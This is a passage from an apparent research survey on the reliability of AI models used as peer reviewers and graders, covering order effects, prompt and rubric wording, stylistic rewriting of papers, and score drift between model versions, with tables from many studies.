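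Putting several documents into a single prompt causes similar problems. In *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (2025), models scored how relevant passages were to a search query. GPT-4o's scores for passages in a batch stayed close to its scores for the same passages one at a time. Claude Sonnet and Amazon's Nova Pro typically gave far lower scores in a batch, except to passages at the very front. Splitting the list into smaller batches produced a new peak in scores at the start of each batch.

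A document's history can also affect its score, for example when an author resubmits a revised paper and the old score is still in the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) compares three kinds of prompt: one with no history, one with a note that the answer is a revision, and one with both that note and an invented earlier score. It concludes that earlier scores make later ones less independent. All the invented scores were below the acceptance threshold, so the experiment could not show whether a high earlier score helps a weak revision.

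### Order effects in human marking

Order also affects human graders. Pei, Wang and Li (2023), in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, analysed marks from a large US university whose grading software lists students alphabetically by default. Work graded later received lower marks, more negative comments and more requests for regrading. When graders worked from Z to A, students with names early in the alphabet received the lower marks, so weaker work by students with late surnames can't explain the pattern. KQED, a US public broadcaster, puts the disadvantage at about 0.6 points out of 100. According to Georgetown University's *unintended consequences of order of grading*, the effect is weaker for assignments with clear right and wrong answers.

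The quality of the previous document also affects ratings, but studies have found opposite effects. Some found a contrast effect, where an average essay looks better after a poor one, and others found an assimilation effect, where the marker stays close to the previous scores. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (2017) reviews early experiments that mostly found contrast, typically with untrained markers and few essays. Its own data, 146,727 scores by 88 trained raters in a Chinese entrance exam, showed assimilation, though more experienced raters were less affected. The exam authority distributed essays at random, so neighbouring essays would not be systematically similar in quality. *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments* found a contrast effect in real admission and hiring interviews, where a strong candidate lowered the next one's rating.

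Scores can also rise over a sequence. The Association for Psychological Science's *Ratings Rise Over Time Because They Feel Easier to Make* describes an experiment in which 168 students read one short story a day, in random order, and tended to rate each story higher than the last. Marking dozens of assignments in one sitting is more tiring than reading one story a day, which may explain the difference.

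These studies make it hard to argue that order effects put models at a disadvantage compared with people. Starting a new session also removes all of a model's memory of the previous document, which a break cannot do for a human marker.

### Criteria, answer options and score labels

A model that reviews one document per session still reads lists in its prompt, such as the score descriptions in a rubric. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) treat a rubric as a multiple-choice question and vary the order of its five score descriptions. They use ten orders in which each score appears twice in each position, so a judge without position bias would choose each position 20 percent of the time.

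When judging summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4 percent of the time and the first 11.5 percent. GPT-OSS 20B chose the first position more often, at 27.8 percent, compared with 16.8 percent for the last. The larger GPT-OSS 120B was close to even.

Xu and colleagues then changed the order of the criteria in prompts that asked for several scores at once, such as coherence and relevance. In 58 of 60 tests, a criterion's score depended significantly on its place in the list. The largest gap between the best and worst positions was 0.80 points on a five-point scale. Novelty scores could therefore differ between a conference form that asks about novelty first and one that asks about it last.

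They also ranked the responses using ten varied orders of the score options and compared the results with rankings from ten runs in one fixed order. The top-ranked response differed for 15 to 41 percent of prompts. Ties may explain part of this difference. At temperature zero, repeated runs in a fixed order mostly return the same whole number, so several of the four candidates may share the top score, while averaging over different orders separates them. This could be why even GPT-OSS 120B, which showed little position bias, changed its top choice for 21 to 38 percent of prompts.

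*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) found that listing the scores from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5 changed 20 to 24 percent of GPT-4o's scores. Using letter grades instead of numbers changed 18 to 20 percent. The study compared each altered prompt with a single run of the original, so some of these changes could be ordinary variation between runs.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) include the missing control, a plain rerun, in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*. They reversed the meaning of the labels, so that 1 stood for excellent and 5 for poor, converted the scores back and compared the result with the rerun. All runs used temperature zero. The table gives the share of identical scores on a benchmark of summaries.

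| Model | Plain rerun | Reversed labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 points |

Gemma and GPT-5.4 change their answers about equally often when the labels are reversed. Almost all of Gemma's changes are due to the labels, whereas most of GPT-5.4's also occur in an ordinary rerun. Across seven models and five benchmarks, reversing the labels reduced agreement by more than two points in 30 of 35 cases.

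### What the remedies remove and cost

The standard remedy for paired comparisons is to run both orders and declare a winner only if the verdicts agree. This cancels a general preference for one position and shows which verdicts depend on order, but it leaves those pairs undecided. If a judge always picks the first document, every pair becomes a tie. Running both orders also doubles an already large number of comparisons. Comparing 150 papers with one another takes 11,175 comparisons in one order and 22,350 in both, while scoring each paper once takes 150 runs. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) explores an approach that needs less computation, trying to predict from a model's internal activity during one comparison whether swapping the order would change the verdict.

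Another option is to estimate the effect of order statistically, an approach that *DIAL* (2026) combines with a limited number of human comparisons. A simple version gives each document a quality θ and adds a bonus δ for coming first:

P(A beats B when A comes first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_A − θ_B + δ)))

If the order varies across comparisons, the data can separate δ from quality without running every pair twice. But a single δ captures only the average preference for a position. It would be about zero for a judge whose verdicts flip equally often in both directions, even though those verdicts would be unreliable.

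Randomising the order of documents costs nothing extra and prevents any document from benefiting systematically from its position, but each verdict still depends on the order drawn. Suppose a judge chooses whichever document comes first on 20 percent of pairs and is otherwise perfectly consistent. With a fixed order, two rounds of judging would agree completely. With a new random order each time, they would disagree on 10 percent of pairs. Randomisation makes the procedure fairer but lowers its measured test-retest reliability, because the position bias now causes disagreement between rounds.

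Averaging over several random orders reduces that error. Xu and colleagues found that averaging scores over ten different orders of the score options improved correlation with human ratings. Three orders achieved 70 percent of that improvement and five achieved 87 percent, while ten runs in the same order achieved only 8 percent. Telling the model to ignore the order had almost no effect. For reversed labels, Kim and colleagues recommend averaging the scores from both directions, which takes one extra run.

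Using one session per document completely removes the influence of other documents, but the model has to read the instructions again each time. With a 500-word rubric and a 10,000-word paper, this adds about 5 percent to the length of the input. With 50-word exam answers, most of the input would be rubric, so grading many answers together is more tempting. Zhou and colleagues recommend a new session for each batch of submissions, but Temkit's results suggest that this is not enough, since five earlier items shifted verdicts as much as fifty did. Where batches are unavoidable, shuffling the documents differently in each run and averaging the scores at least prevents the same documents from always coming last.

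## Rewording the instructions or the document

In practice, instructions and documents vary in wording as well as order. Two conferences using the same model would write different instructions, and two authors could describe the same experiment in very different prose. Researchers have tested how AI reviewers respond to both kinds of rewording.

### When two prompts are the same test

If two differently worded prompts are strictly parallel forms of one test, their scores correlate as closely with each other as two runs of one prompt do. A standard formula checks this by removing the effect of rerun noise:

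correlation between true scores = r_AB / √(r_AA × r_BB)

Here r_AB is the correlation between prompts A and B, and r_AA and r_BB are the correlations between reruns of each prompt. If all three correlations are 0.80, the result is 1, and the two prompts produce the same ranking of the papers apart from chance. If r_AB is only 0.60 and the other two are still 0.80, the result is 0.75, so the prompts partly measure different things. If the result is 1 but B gives lower scores, B is a harsher version of the same test.

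Low agreement between two prompts is a fault only if both are meant to elicit the same judgement. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, count only surface edits as versions of one prompt. They treat a full paraphrase or a reordered rubric as a new test, arguing that such changes substantially alter a model's output. This reasoning is risky, because if every rewording that changes the scores counts as a new test, no reviewer can ever fail. It is safer to decide from the meaning of the instructions, before seeing any scores. A faithful paraphrase is then still the same test, while a prompt that changes the criteria (novelty instead of soundness), the scale (whole numbers instead of half points) or the framing (a strict senior reviewer instead of a helpful colleague) is a different one.

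Rewording the instructions can change scores substantially. Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, had DeepSeek-V3.2 rate 7,083 ICLR 2024 papers under ten prompts. With just the paper and the review form, the model's ratings averaged 1.46 points above the human ratings. A longer prompt, which among other things advised choosing the lower rating when undecided, reduced the gap to 0.20, while the rank correlation with human ratings barely changed (0.377 and 0.387). Another prompt told the model to form a rating and then usually lower it by about a point. The gap almost disappeared, but the rank correlation fell to 0.321.

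Across all ten prompts, the average rating varied by 1.41 points and the rank correlation with human ratings stayed between 0.32 and 0.42. The model could still have ranked the papers differently under different prompts, because two sets of scores can each correlate at 0.38 with human ratings and hardly at all with each other. Applying the formula above requires the correlation between scores from different prompts, and reruns of each prompt.

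### Typos, line breaks and synonyms

Choi and colleagues made three edited versions of each prompt. One had typos in a few prominent words ("task" became "tsak"), one had extra line breaks, and one replaced five verbs or adjectives with synonyms ("evaluate" became "assess"). Seven models, run at temperature zero, used the original and edited prompts to score summaries, chatbot replies and generated images. None of this material is as long or technical as a research paper.

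The analysis uses item response theory, a family of models from educational testing that estimates the ability of examinees and the properties of questions from the same answers. Documents take the place of examinees, and versions of the prompt take the place of questions. The probability that document j receives a score of at least k under prompt version p is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_p (θ_j − β_pk)))

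θ_j is the document's quality and is the same for all four versions. β_pk is the quality at which a document has an even chance of scoring k or more, and α_p is how sharply that version separates better documents from worse ones. Suppose the threshold for a 4 is 0.5 with the original prompt and 0.8 with typos, and α is 2 for both. A document with θ = 0.5 then has a 50 percent chance of a 4 or better with the original and a 35 percent chance with the typos. The model attributes this drop to the prompt, because θ has not changed. θ comes entirely from the judge's own ratings, however, so it is closer to the judge's settled opinion (T in the true-score model) than to the document's actual merit.

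Choi and colleagues derive two measures of consistency. Marginal reliability, ρ, is the share of the variance in estimated θ that comes from differences between documents rather than uncertainty in the estimates. They consider 0.70 or more acceptable. For the second measure, C_V, they calculate how much θ varies among documents with the same score and average this over the scores, separately for each of the four prompt versions. C_V is the standard deviation of the four averages divided by their mean, and they accept values up to 0.10. The table gives the results for two models that scored summaries.

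| Criterion | GPT-4o, C_V | GPT-4o, ρ | GPT-4o-mini, C_V | GPT-4o-mini, ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| Factual consistency | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Fluency | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Coherence | 0.29 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.92 |

No model passed both tests on every criterion. Larger models usually had a lower C_V on text, although GPT-4o did worse than its smaller version on coherence. For images, ρ was high (0.80 to 0.96) but C_V ranged from 0.16 to 1.32. Choi and colleagues interpret this to mean that the models rank reliably under any one prompt but are strongly sensitive to its wording.

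C_V cannot detect a uniform shift in scores. If typos lowered every score by exactly one point, the same documents would still share a score, so C_V would not change. The thresholds β would show the shift, but C_V does not use them. The comparison also lacks a plain rerun of the original prompt, so some of the apparent sensitivity to wording could be ordinary rerun noise, even at temperature zero.

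The prompts themselves may have contributed. The published prompt for summaries contains instructions to rate from 1 to 3 and then to give numbers from 1 to 5, so a trivial edit might change which scale the model uses. Substituting synonyms can also change a prompt's meaning. One edited prompt replaced "consistent" with "coherent" and "sophisticated" with "complex", when coherence and complexity were among the qualities being scored.

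Clearer instructions made scores more consistent in some cases. With fuller definitions of the criteria for chatbot replies, GPT-4o's C_V for naturalness fell from 0.28 to 0.10, and to 0.01 when the model also had to explain its reasoning. Choi and colleagues recommend both changes. But for GPT-4o-mini, adding the reasoning step raised C_V on all five criteria, so this advice needs testing on each model.

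### Steady averages and unstable papers

In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) tested five prompts by having six models review 984 full research papers submitted to ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system of several computational-linguistics conferences. The four open-weight models reviewed each paper three times per prompt. For each run, the researchers calculated the average error, meaning the average distance between the model's overall score and the mean human score on a scale from 1 to 5.

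For the same model, the average error varied by up to about 0.25 points between prompts, but its standard deviation between runs of one prompt was only about 0.02 points. Individual papers' scores were unstable even with the prompt held fixed, and 40.5 percent of papers received at least one different score in three runs.

All three findings can hold because independent errors cancel in an average. If the error on each paper varies from run to run with a standard deviation of half a point, the average over 984 papers has a standard deviation of 0.5/√984, or about 0.016, which is close to the reported figure. A prompt that makes the model harsher shifts most scores in the same direction, and averaging over more papers does not remove that shift.

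A stable average error is therefore not evidence of test-retest reliability. Giving every paper a 2.5 would produce an average error of 0.68 in every run, and the best combination of model and prompt had an error only slightly lower, at 0.65. Variation in single scores affects an author whose paper gets one review, but a researcher comparing two models over a thousand papers can mostly ignore it and should worry about the choice of prompt.

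The five prompts give different instructions, so they are not parallel forms. The shortest only requests scores from 1 to 5. A second mentions an acceptance rate of 25 to 30 percent, asks for a slightly conservative reviewer and allows half points. A third requires a whole number, and the strictest describes a senior reviewer who is sceptical by default. A model that gives lower scores under that prompt is following instructions, so the 0.25 points measure how much the choice of prompt matters rather than sensitivity to wording.

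The prompt also affected how often scores changed between runs. The table shows the share of papers with at least one different score in three runs.

| Prompt | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 3.6 35B | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 17.3% | 17.8% | 84.7% | 74.0% |
| Acceptance rate, half points | 35.8% | 21.2% | 79.1% | 61.5% |
| Machine-learning conference, whole numbers | 18.4% | 10.5% | 60.8% | 48.1% |
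| ACL guidelines | 22.3% | 8.8% | 70.5% | 56.4% |
| ACL guidelines, strict senior reviewer | 27.2% | 27.2% | 51.5% | 16.9% |

The strict persona made GPT-OSS far more repeatable but Llama less repeatable. GPT-OSS may have improved because the persona pushed most papers towards the same low score, which raises exact agreement without improving the ranking. The scoring scale also affects repeatability. With half points allowed, Gemma changed its score for 35.8 percent of papers, but by more than half a point for only 7.9 percent. With only whole points allowed, it changed its score for 18.4 percent, each time by at least a full point.

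Macharla Vasu and colleagues shortened the instructions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three steps, removing the criteria, the descriptions of the rating levels and finally the sub-scores. They conclude that reviewers are insensitive to how the task is worded. That is fair for the preference they were studying, which was for confident prose and persisted under the two shorter prompts they tested it with. But the average rating rose from 4.3 to 4.7 on a ten-point scale, crossing their acceptance threshold of 4.5.

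### Rewriting the paper

In the main part of that study, Macharla Vasu and colleagues kept the instructions fixed and reworded 504 papers from ICLR 2026. They told Claude Opus 5 to write four versions of each paper without changing its claims, results or citations. One version imitated the academic English of native speakers and another that of non-native speakers, without introducing grammatical errors. The other two expressed high and low confidence. The low-confidence versions had 13.6 hedging words such as "may" or "likely" per thousand words, compared with 0.8 in the high-confidence versions and 1.5 in the originals.

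All six reviewing models gave the native and non-native versions almost identical average ratings. Confidence had a consistent effect. The table compares this effect with the standard deviation of each model's ratings across repeated reviews of the same paper.

| Model | Standard deviation between reruns | Average advantage of confident version | Accepted only when confident | Accepted only when cautious |
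|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.24 | 0.22 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3 VL | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

For every model, the average effect of confident wording is smaller than one standard deviation of rerun noise. The effect is still real, because it nearly always favours the confident version, while noise is equally likely to favour either. For a single paper, though, chance often matters more. Sonnet reached different decisions on the confident and cautious versions of 24 percent of papers, favouring the confident version in 21.0 percent and the cautious one in 2.8 percent. It also reached different decisions on the native and non-native versions of 16 percent, with almost as many changes in one direction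 as in the other. Most of the 24 percent would therefore probably have occurred with any rewrite, so the difference between 21.0 and 2.8 percent better measures the style effect.

Rewriting a paper can also change its score regardless of the intended style. Gemini rated the originals 5.29 on average, Claude's confident rewrites 4.74 and its cautious rewrites 4.52. Even the confident rewrites scored 0.55 points lower than the originals, more than twice the 0.22-point gap between the two styles. The rewrites also dropped all references to appendices, which may have made the papers look less thorough.

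*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by rewriting papers in opposite directions. Two models produced 4,080 versions of 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, most of which changed one aspect of the presentation. Five models then reviewed the versions. The table shows the average change from the original.

| Aspect | Change when strengthened | Change when weakened | Gap |
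|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on the reported evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Assertiveness about novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Breadth of claimed scope | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Prominence of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Technical formality | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Complexity of language | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

The formal and plain versions both scored slightly above the originals, so a study that tested only one style might have attributed to it an effect of rewriting itself. The largest score gaps between versions are about one rerun standard deviation for the steadier models in the previous table. A second, stricter prompt told reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. It lowered the average score by 1.36 points but did not consistently shrink the gaps. For the emphasis on evidence, the gap was 0.46 under the standard prompt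 and 0.72 under the strict one.

Li and colleagues also report that papers with low original scores tended to rise after rewriting and papers with high scores tended to fall. Rerun noise alone would produce this pattern through regression to the mean. If the average score is 6 and reruns correlate at 0.6, a paper that first scores 3 will score 6 − 0.6 × 3 = 4.2 on average the next time, without any rewriting. The study has about one review for each combination of manuscript, model and prompt, so many of the low original scores were low partly by chance. Consistent with this explanation, low-scoring papers rose even when the rewrite played down their evidence, and the pattern did not appear when Li and colleagues grouped the papers by human ratings.

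Baumann and colleagues gave a model a paper and an AI review of it, and asked for a rewrite with no new experiments. Across 60 ICLR papers and 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and reviewing model, scores rose by an average of 0.45 on a ten-point scale. If reruns vary with a standard deviation of about 0.5, as for several models above, the average change across 60 papers would have a standard error of about 0.09, so chance can't explain the rise. But all the rewrites were meant to improve the paper, so the experiment can't separate the value of particular changes from the effect of having a model rewrite the text.

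Hatzel and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a rerun control. Qwen 3.6 reviewed and edited each paper for ten rounds, making only superficial changes.

| | Score rose | Score unchanged | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superficial edits, ten rounds | 36.0% | 41.7% | 22.4% |
| Repeated reviews, no edits | 27.1% | 44.7% | 28.2% |

They report that 36 percent of papers scored higher after editing, but 27 percent scored higher without any editing. The average effect of the edits was small, at 0.20 standard deviations. A prompt modelled on that of Baumann and colleagues, without the instructions that could lead to more than cosmetic changes, had an effect of only 0.07, which was not significant at the study's strict threshold.

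### Does a changed score mean an unreliable reviewer?

A score that changes after a rewrite is weak evidence of unreliability. The change may be rerun noise, as many of the changes above were. A consistent preference for confident prose is a different problem, because it is part of the true score. Papers differ in how confidently they are written, so this preference spreads out their true scores and can even raise test-retest reliability. If the preference is a defect, it makes the scores less valid, not less reliable.

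Whether a higher score after rewriting is a defect depends on what the score should measure. Most review forms ask about clarity, and a paper that explains its method better deserves a higher mark for it. A clearer explanation may also let a reviewer verify a proof that had seemed doubtful, which would justify a higher soundness mark too. Baumann and colleagues answer the objection that rewriting improves papers by saying that the changes are purely textual and tailored to the reviewer's preferences, and that widespread rewriting would make papers more alike. Their word counts show mainly stylistic changes, including more hedging and emphasis, and they describe most of the more substantive additions as interpretations that the experiments don't support. This makes real improvement less likely, but nobody measured whether the new versions were easier to understand.

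Scoring each criterion separately shows which judgments change when a paper is reworded. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that native-style English raised the clarity score for four of the six models and left the scores for soundness, significance and evidence largely unchanged, which is how a good reviewer should respond. Confident wording raised the scores for soundness, significance and evidence for all six models, although the experiments and results were the same.

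Even this isn't conclusive, because hedging can change what a paper claims. A reader who compares "the method improves accuracy" with "the method may improve accuracy" might reasonably infer that the second rests on weaker evidence. An automated check of factual consistency gave the cautious versions 0.895 out of 1, the lowest of the four styles, and 0.935 once the researchers removed the hedging and emphasis. The cautious versions are also an extreme case, with hedging at nine times the original rate. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores given by all three models tested, but so did adding emphatic words to the cautious versions, so these models do not simply give higher scores to bolder wording.

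A decisive experiment would need several versions of each paper: the original, a neutral rewrite by the same model, and rewrites in opposite styles. Experts would confirm that the versions make the same claims. The AI reviewer would score each version several times, so that the effect of style could be distinguished from rerun noise and from the effect of rewriting. Other experts, unaware of the experiment's purpose, would each read one version and score its clarity and soundness. If style changed their scores as much as the model's, the model would be responding to the text as informed readers do. If style changed the model's soundness scores but not the experts', that would be good evidence of bias.

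A model that agreed with the experts could still be biased by style, since people have style biases too. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that reviewers rate the same abstract lower when its English seems non-native. The experts would therefore also have to check whether the evidence supports the claims, because the answer should not depend on style.

Because human reviewers disagree, this comparison would require many papers, but it is feasible. Given the variation between reviewers at NeurIPS 2014, an experiment would need roughly 140 to 190 papers, each read in both styles by different experts, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as Sonnet's 0.41 points. NeurIPS had far more papers than that reviewed twice in 2021.

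## Changing the model or its version

A second model is the nearest AI counterpart to a second human reviewer, because human reviewers differ in training, tastes and standards, while reruns of one model do not. Models differ in severity. In the essay-scoring audit *LLM Judges as Raters*, 12 models marked 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and the harshest model's average was 219 points below the most lenient one's. On English essays that trained people had also marked, the standard deviation of severity was 8 to 15 times as large among models as among people. However, exam markers practise on a shared rubric before they start, and nobody had calibrated the models to one another. Models also rank documents differently. In Leysen and colleagues' experiment, rank correlations between pairs of the six models ranged from 0.15 to 0.66.

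A harsh human reviewer affects a handful of papers, but a harsh model affects every paper it reviews. When the provider replaces the model, all the scores can shift at once. This change in the scores that successive versions give the same documents is called version drift. Different models also learn from much of the same text, so they may make the same mistakes more often than different people do.

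### Twenty models on the same submissions

Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026. To see how such version changes affect review scores, Guo gave twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the same 24 ICLR 2027 submissions, drawn at random from papers with low, medium and high human ratings. The models reviewed them in November 2026, after the first human reviews and a month before the decisions.

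The timing matters because models remember older papers. Given only the titles of 60 papers from the previous year's conference, Claude Opus 5.5 named a first author for 27 and was right every time. Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 of the older papers it reported recognising, compared with about 5 expected from its record on similar papers. A test on papers with known decisions may therefore partly measure memory.

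The table shows each model's accept share, the share of papers that it rated 3 or 4.

| Reviewer | Release in 2026 | Accept share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 12% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September | 33% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 8% |
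| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | November | 8% |
| Eight OpenAI models | July to October | 0–29% |
| Human reviewers | | 31% |

Guo then repeated the largest contrasts on random samples in a preregistered test. On 183 submissions, the accept share fell from 62 percent with Opus 4.6 to 10 percent with Opus 5.5, a drop of 52 points (95 percent interval 45 to 58). On 60 submissions, it fell from 68 percent with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15 percent with Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a drop of 53 points (40 to 65).

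Rerun noise can't explain drops of this size. In reruns, 0 to 5 of the 22 to 24 papers crossed the line, some of them upward. Between versions, 95 papers crossed downward for Opus and 32 for Gemini, and none crossed upward. Cohen's kappa between the two Opus versions works out to about 0.13 on the 183 papers, although each version had a kappa of about 0.8 or more with its own rerun.

Of eleven replacements of a model with its next generation, six lowered the accept share by 25 to 71 percentage points, and five changed it by 12 points or less. The Gemini drop on the 24 papers was 71 points if Hydrogen is counted as the successor and 46 if Argon is.

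Clearer instructions did not close the gap between the two models. When the prompt said that about 30 percent of submissions are accepted, Opus 4.6 rose to 92 percent and Opus 5.5 stayed at 12. The software around the model had a larger effect. Anthropic's command-line client adds its own instructions, and replacing them with a single line lowered Opus 4.6 to 57 percent without changing any of Opus 5.5's ratings, which still left a gap of 43 points.

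### Swapping critiques between versions

A newer version might give lower ratings because it finds more faults or because it gives a lower rating for the same faults. To separate these possibilities, Guo had both Opus versions review 79 papers, then had each version rate both sets of critiques. As in the rerun test of fixed critiques, the raters saw neither the original scores nor the papers. The table shows the share of critiques rated 3 or 4, with two batches of papers combined.

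| | Rated by Opus 4.6 | Rated by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Critique by Opus 4.6 | 28% | 50% |
| Critique by Opus 5.5 | 0% | 7% |

Replacing the older critique with the newer one lowers the accept share by 28 points when Opus 4.6 does the rating and by 43 when Opus 5.5 does, or about 35 on average. Changing the rater from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 while keeping the same critiques raises the accept share by about 14 points on average.

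The remaining part of the drop comes from how far each version's own review departs from its critique. In their full reviews, the two versions accepted 65 and 14 percent of the papers. Opus 4.6 was therefore 37 points more generous than its rating of its own critiques, and Opus 5.5 only 7 points more generous, a difference of 30. Together the three parts give the whole change:

−35 (critique) + 14 (rater) − 30 (review compared with own critique) = −51 points

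The effect of the rater was less stable than the effect of the critique. When the raters could also see the paper, Opus 5.5 became the harsher one, by 14 points on 22 papers. The effect of the critique was 36 points when the raters could see the paper, and 35 when the rater was GPT-6.1 Sol, which had written neither critique. It fell to 24 points after another model rewrote the critiques in neutral language, so harsher wording seems to account for about a third of the effect.

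Most of the rest probably comes from the number of weaknesses listed. The rewritten critiques listed a median of 27 per paper for Opus 5.5 and 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the weaknesses of 30 papers against the text and found support for 83 percent of those from Opus 5.5 and 87 percent of those from Opus 4.6. An author who wants a thorough list might call the new version an improvement, even if many of the extra weaknesses are minor, but a conference that kept its old cut-off would reject nearly everything.

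### Similar rankings, different thresholds

Shifting every score by the same amount leaves the ranking intact, with a rank correlation of 1, but changes how many papers pass a fixed cut-off. Something similar happened with the two versions of Opus. The percentiles they assigned to 57 papers had a rank correlation of 0.73, but their accept shares differed by 44 percentage points.

The correlation of 0.73 between the two versions is below 1 partly because of rerun noise. Percentiles from two runs of the same version correlated at 0.94 for one version and 0.87 for the other. Applying the correction used earlier for two prompts gives 0.73 / √(0.94 × 0.87), or about 0.81. This figure is approximate because the reruns covered different papers from the comparison between versions, but it suggests that without rerun noise the two versions' rankings would be similar but not identical.

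The two product lines changed in different ways. Opus 4.6 gave a 3 to papers it placed above about the 42nd percentile, while Opus 5.5 used a threshold of about the 52nd and also placed the typical paper lower. Both Gemini models used a threshold near the 60th percentile, but the median paper's percentile fell from 75 to 56.5 between versions. The narrow range of ratings makes the effect worse in both cases. Because 473 of the 475 reviews gave a 2 or a 3, a modest change in severity can move many papers from one rating to the other.

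One remedy is to accept each version's top 30 percent instead of every paper rated 3 or more. With this rule, the two Opus versions made the same decision on an average of 46.5 out of 56 papers, compared with 32 using the raw ratings, and kappa rose from about 0.2 to 0.6. Still, only about 12 of the 17 papers each version accepted were the same, and the rule brought neither version measurably closer to the human ratings. Versions also don't always rank papers similarly. Two generations of OpenAI's small Luna model had a rank correlation of only 0.10, on at most 22 papers.

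Guo separately tested how good these rankings are, using papers with three human reviews. Guo took the average of two reviewers as the reference and checked whether a model or the third reviewer came closer to it. The differences in the table are medians over repeated draws of the third reviewer.

| Model | Papers | Model's correlation | Third reviewer's correlation | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
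| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.21 | −0.01 to 0.42 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 119 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.17 | −0.04 to 0.37 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 119 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.17 | −0.04 to 0.36 |

All three models did better than the third reviewer, but the intervals are wide enough to include both no advantage and a very large one. The models also had a finer scale, with percentiles instead of four ratings. Reducing the percentiles to four levels hardly changed the differences, though the interval for Opus 5.5 just excluded zero after this change. A harder problem is that some of the human reviewers probably used AI themselves, which would raise a model's correlation with the reference. Guo has registered tests of whether the rankings predict ICLR's decisions, which are due on 16 December 2026.

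### Version changes in other tasks

Newer models are not always stricter, though the conference results might suggest they are. *LLM Judges as Raters* compared five pairs of versions on the Brazilian essays and found shifts in both directions, all larger than chance would produce.

| Version change | Change in average mark, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
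| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between grading one year group and the next, marks would fall by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, even if the students wrote equally well.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the assumption of growing strictness with three pairs of open-weight models that scored research proposals. They describe a version as a function

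s = g(w · z + b)

where z is its assessment of criteria such as soundness and novelty, w is the weight on each criterion, b is its general leniency, and g turns the total into a score. If only b changes, the order of the proposals survives, and a correction estimated from a few rescored proposals repairs the scores. If w changes, some proposals swap places, and someone has to rescore them all with the new version. If g becomes flat, the scores no longer distinguish one proposal from another, and no correction can help.

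Qwen 3.6 was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than Qwen 3.5, mostly because b changed. Gemma 4 looked stricter than Gemma 3 on a small set of test proposals, but on the main set the difference could have been chance. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, and the number of defects it listed separated sound proposals from flawed ones, so only the final scoring step had failed. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in scores, and the same version scored code reviews without this problem.

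In these terms, the drift in Opus looks mostly like a change in b, with some change in w. The two GPT models that rated 23 of 24 papers a 2 have a problem more like Mistral's.

### Shared errors

Using several models protects against the biases of one only if the others have different biases. For example, if three models all score papers without a mathematical proof four points too low but are otherwise accurate, their average score for those papers will also be four points too low.

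| Paper | Deserved score | Contains a proof | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | No | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | No | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | Yes | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | Yes | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | Yes | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The three models agree perfectly, so any kappa, alpha or ICC between them is 1. However, their scores have a correlation of only 0.39 with the deserved scores, and averaging them doesn't change that. A conference that used these scores to pick the top two papers would accept papers 3 and 4 and reject the two best.

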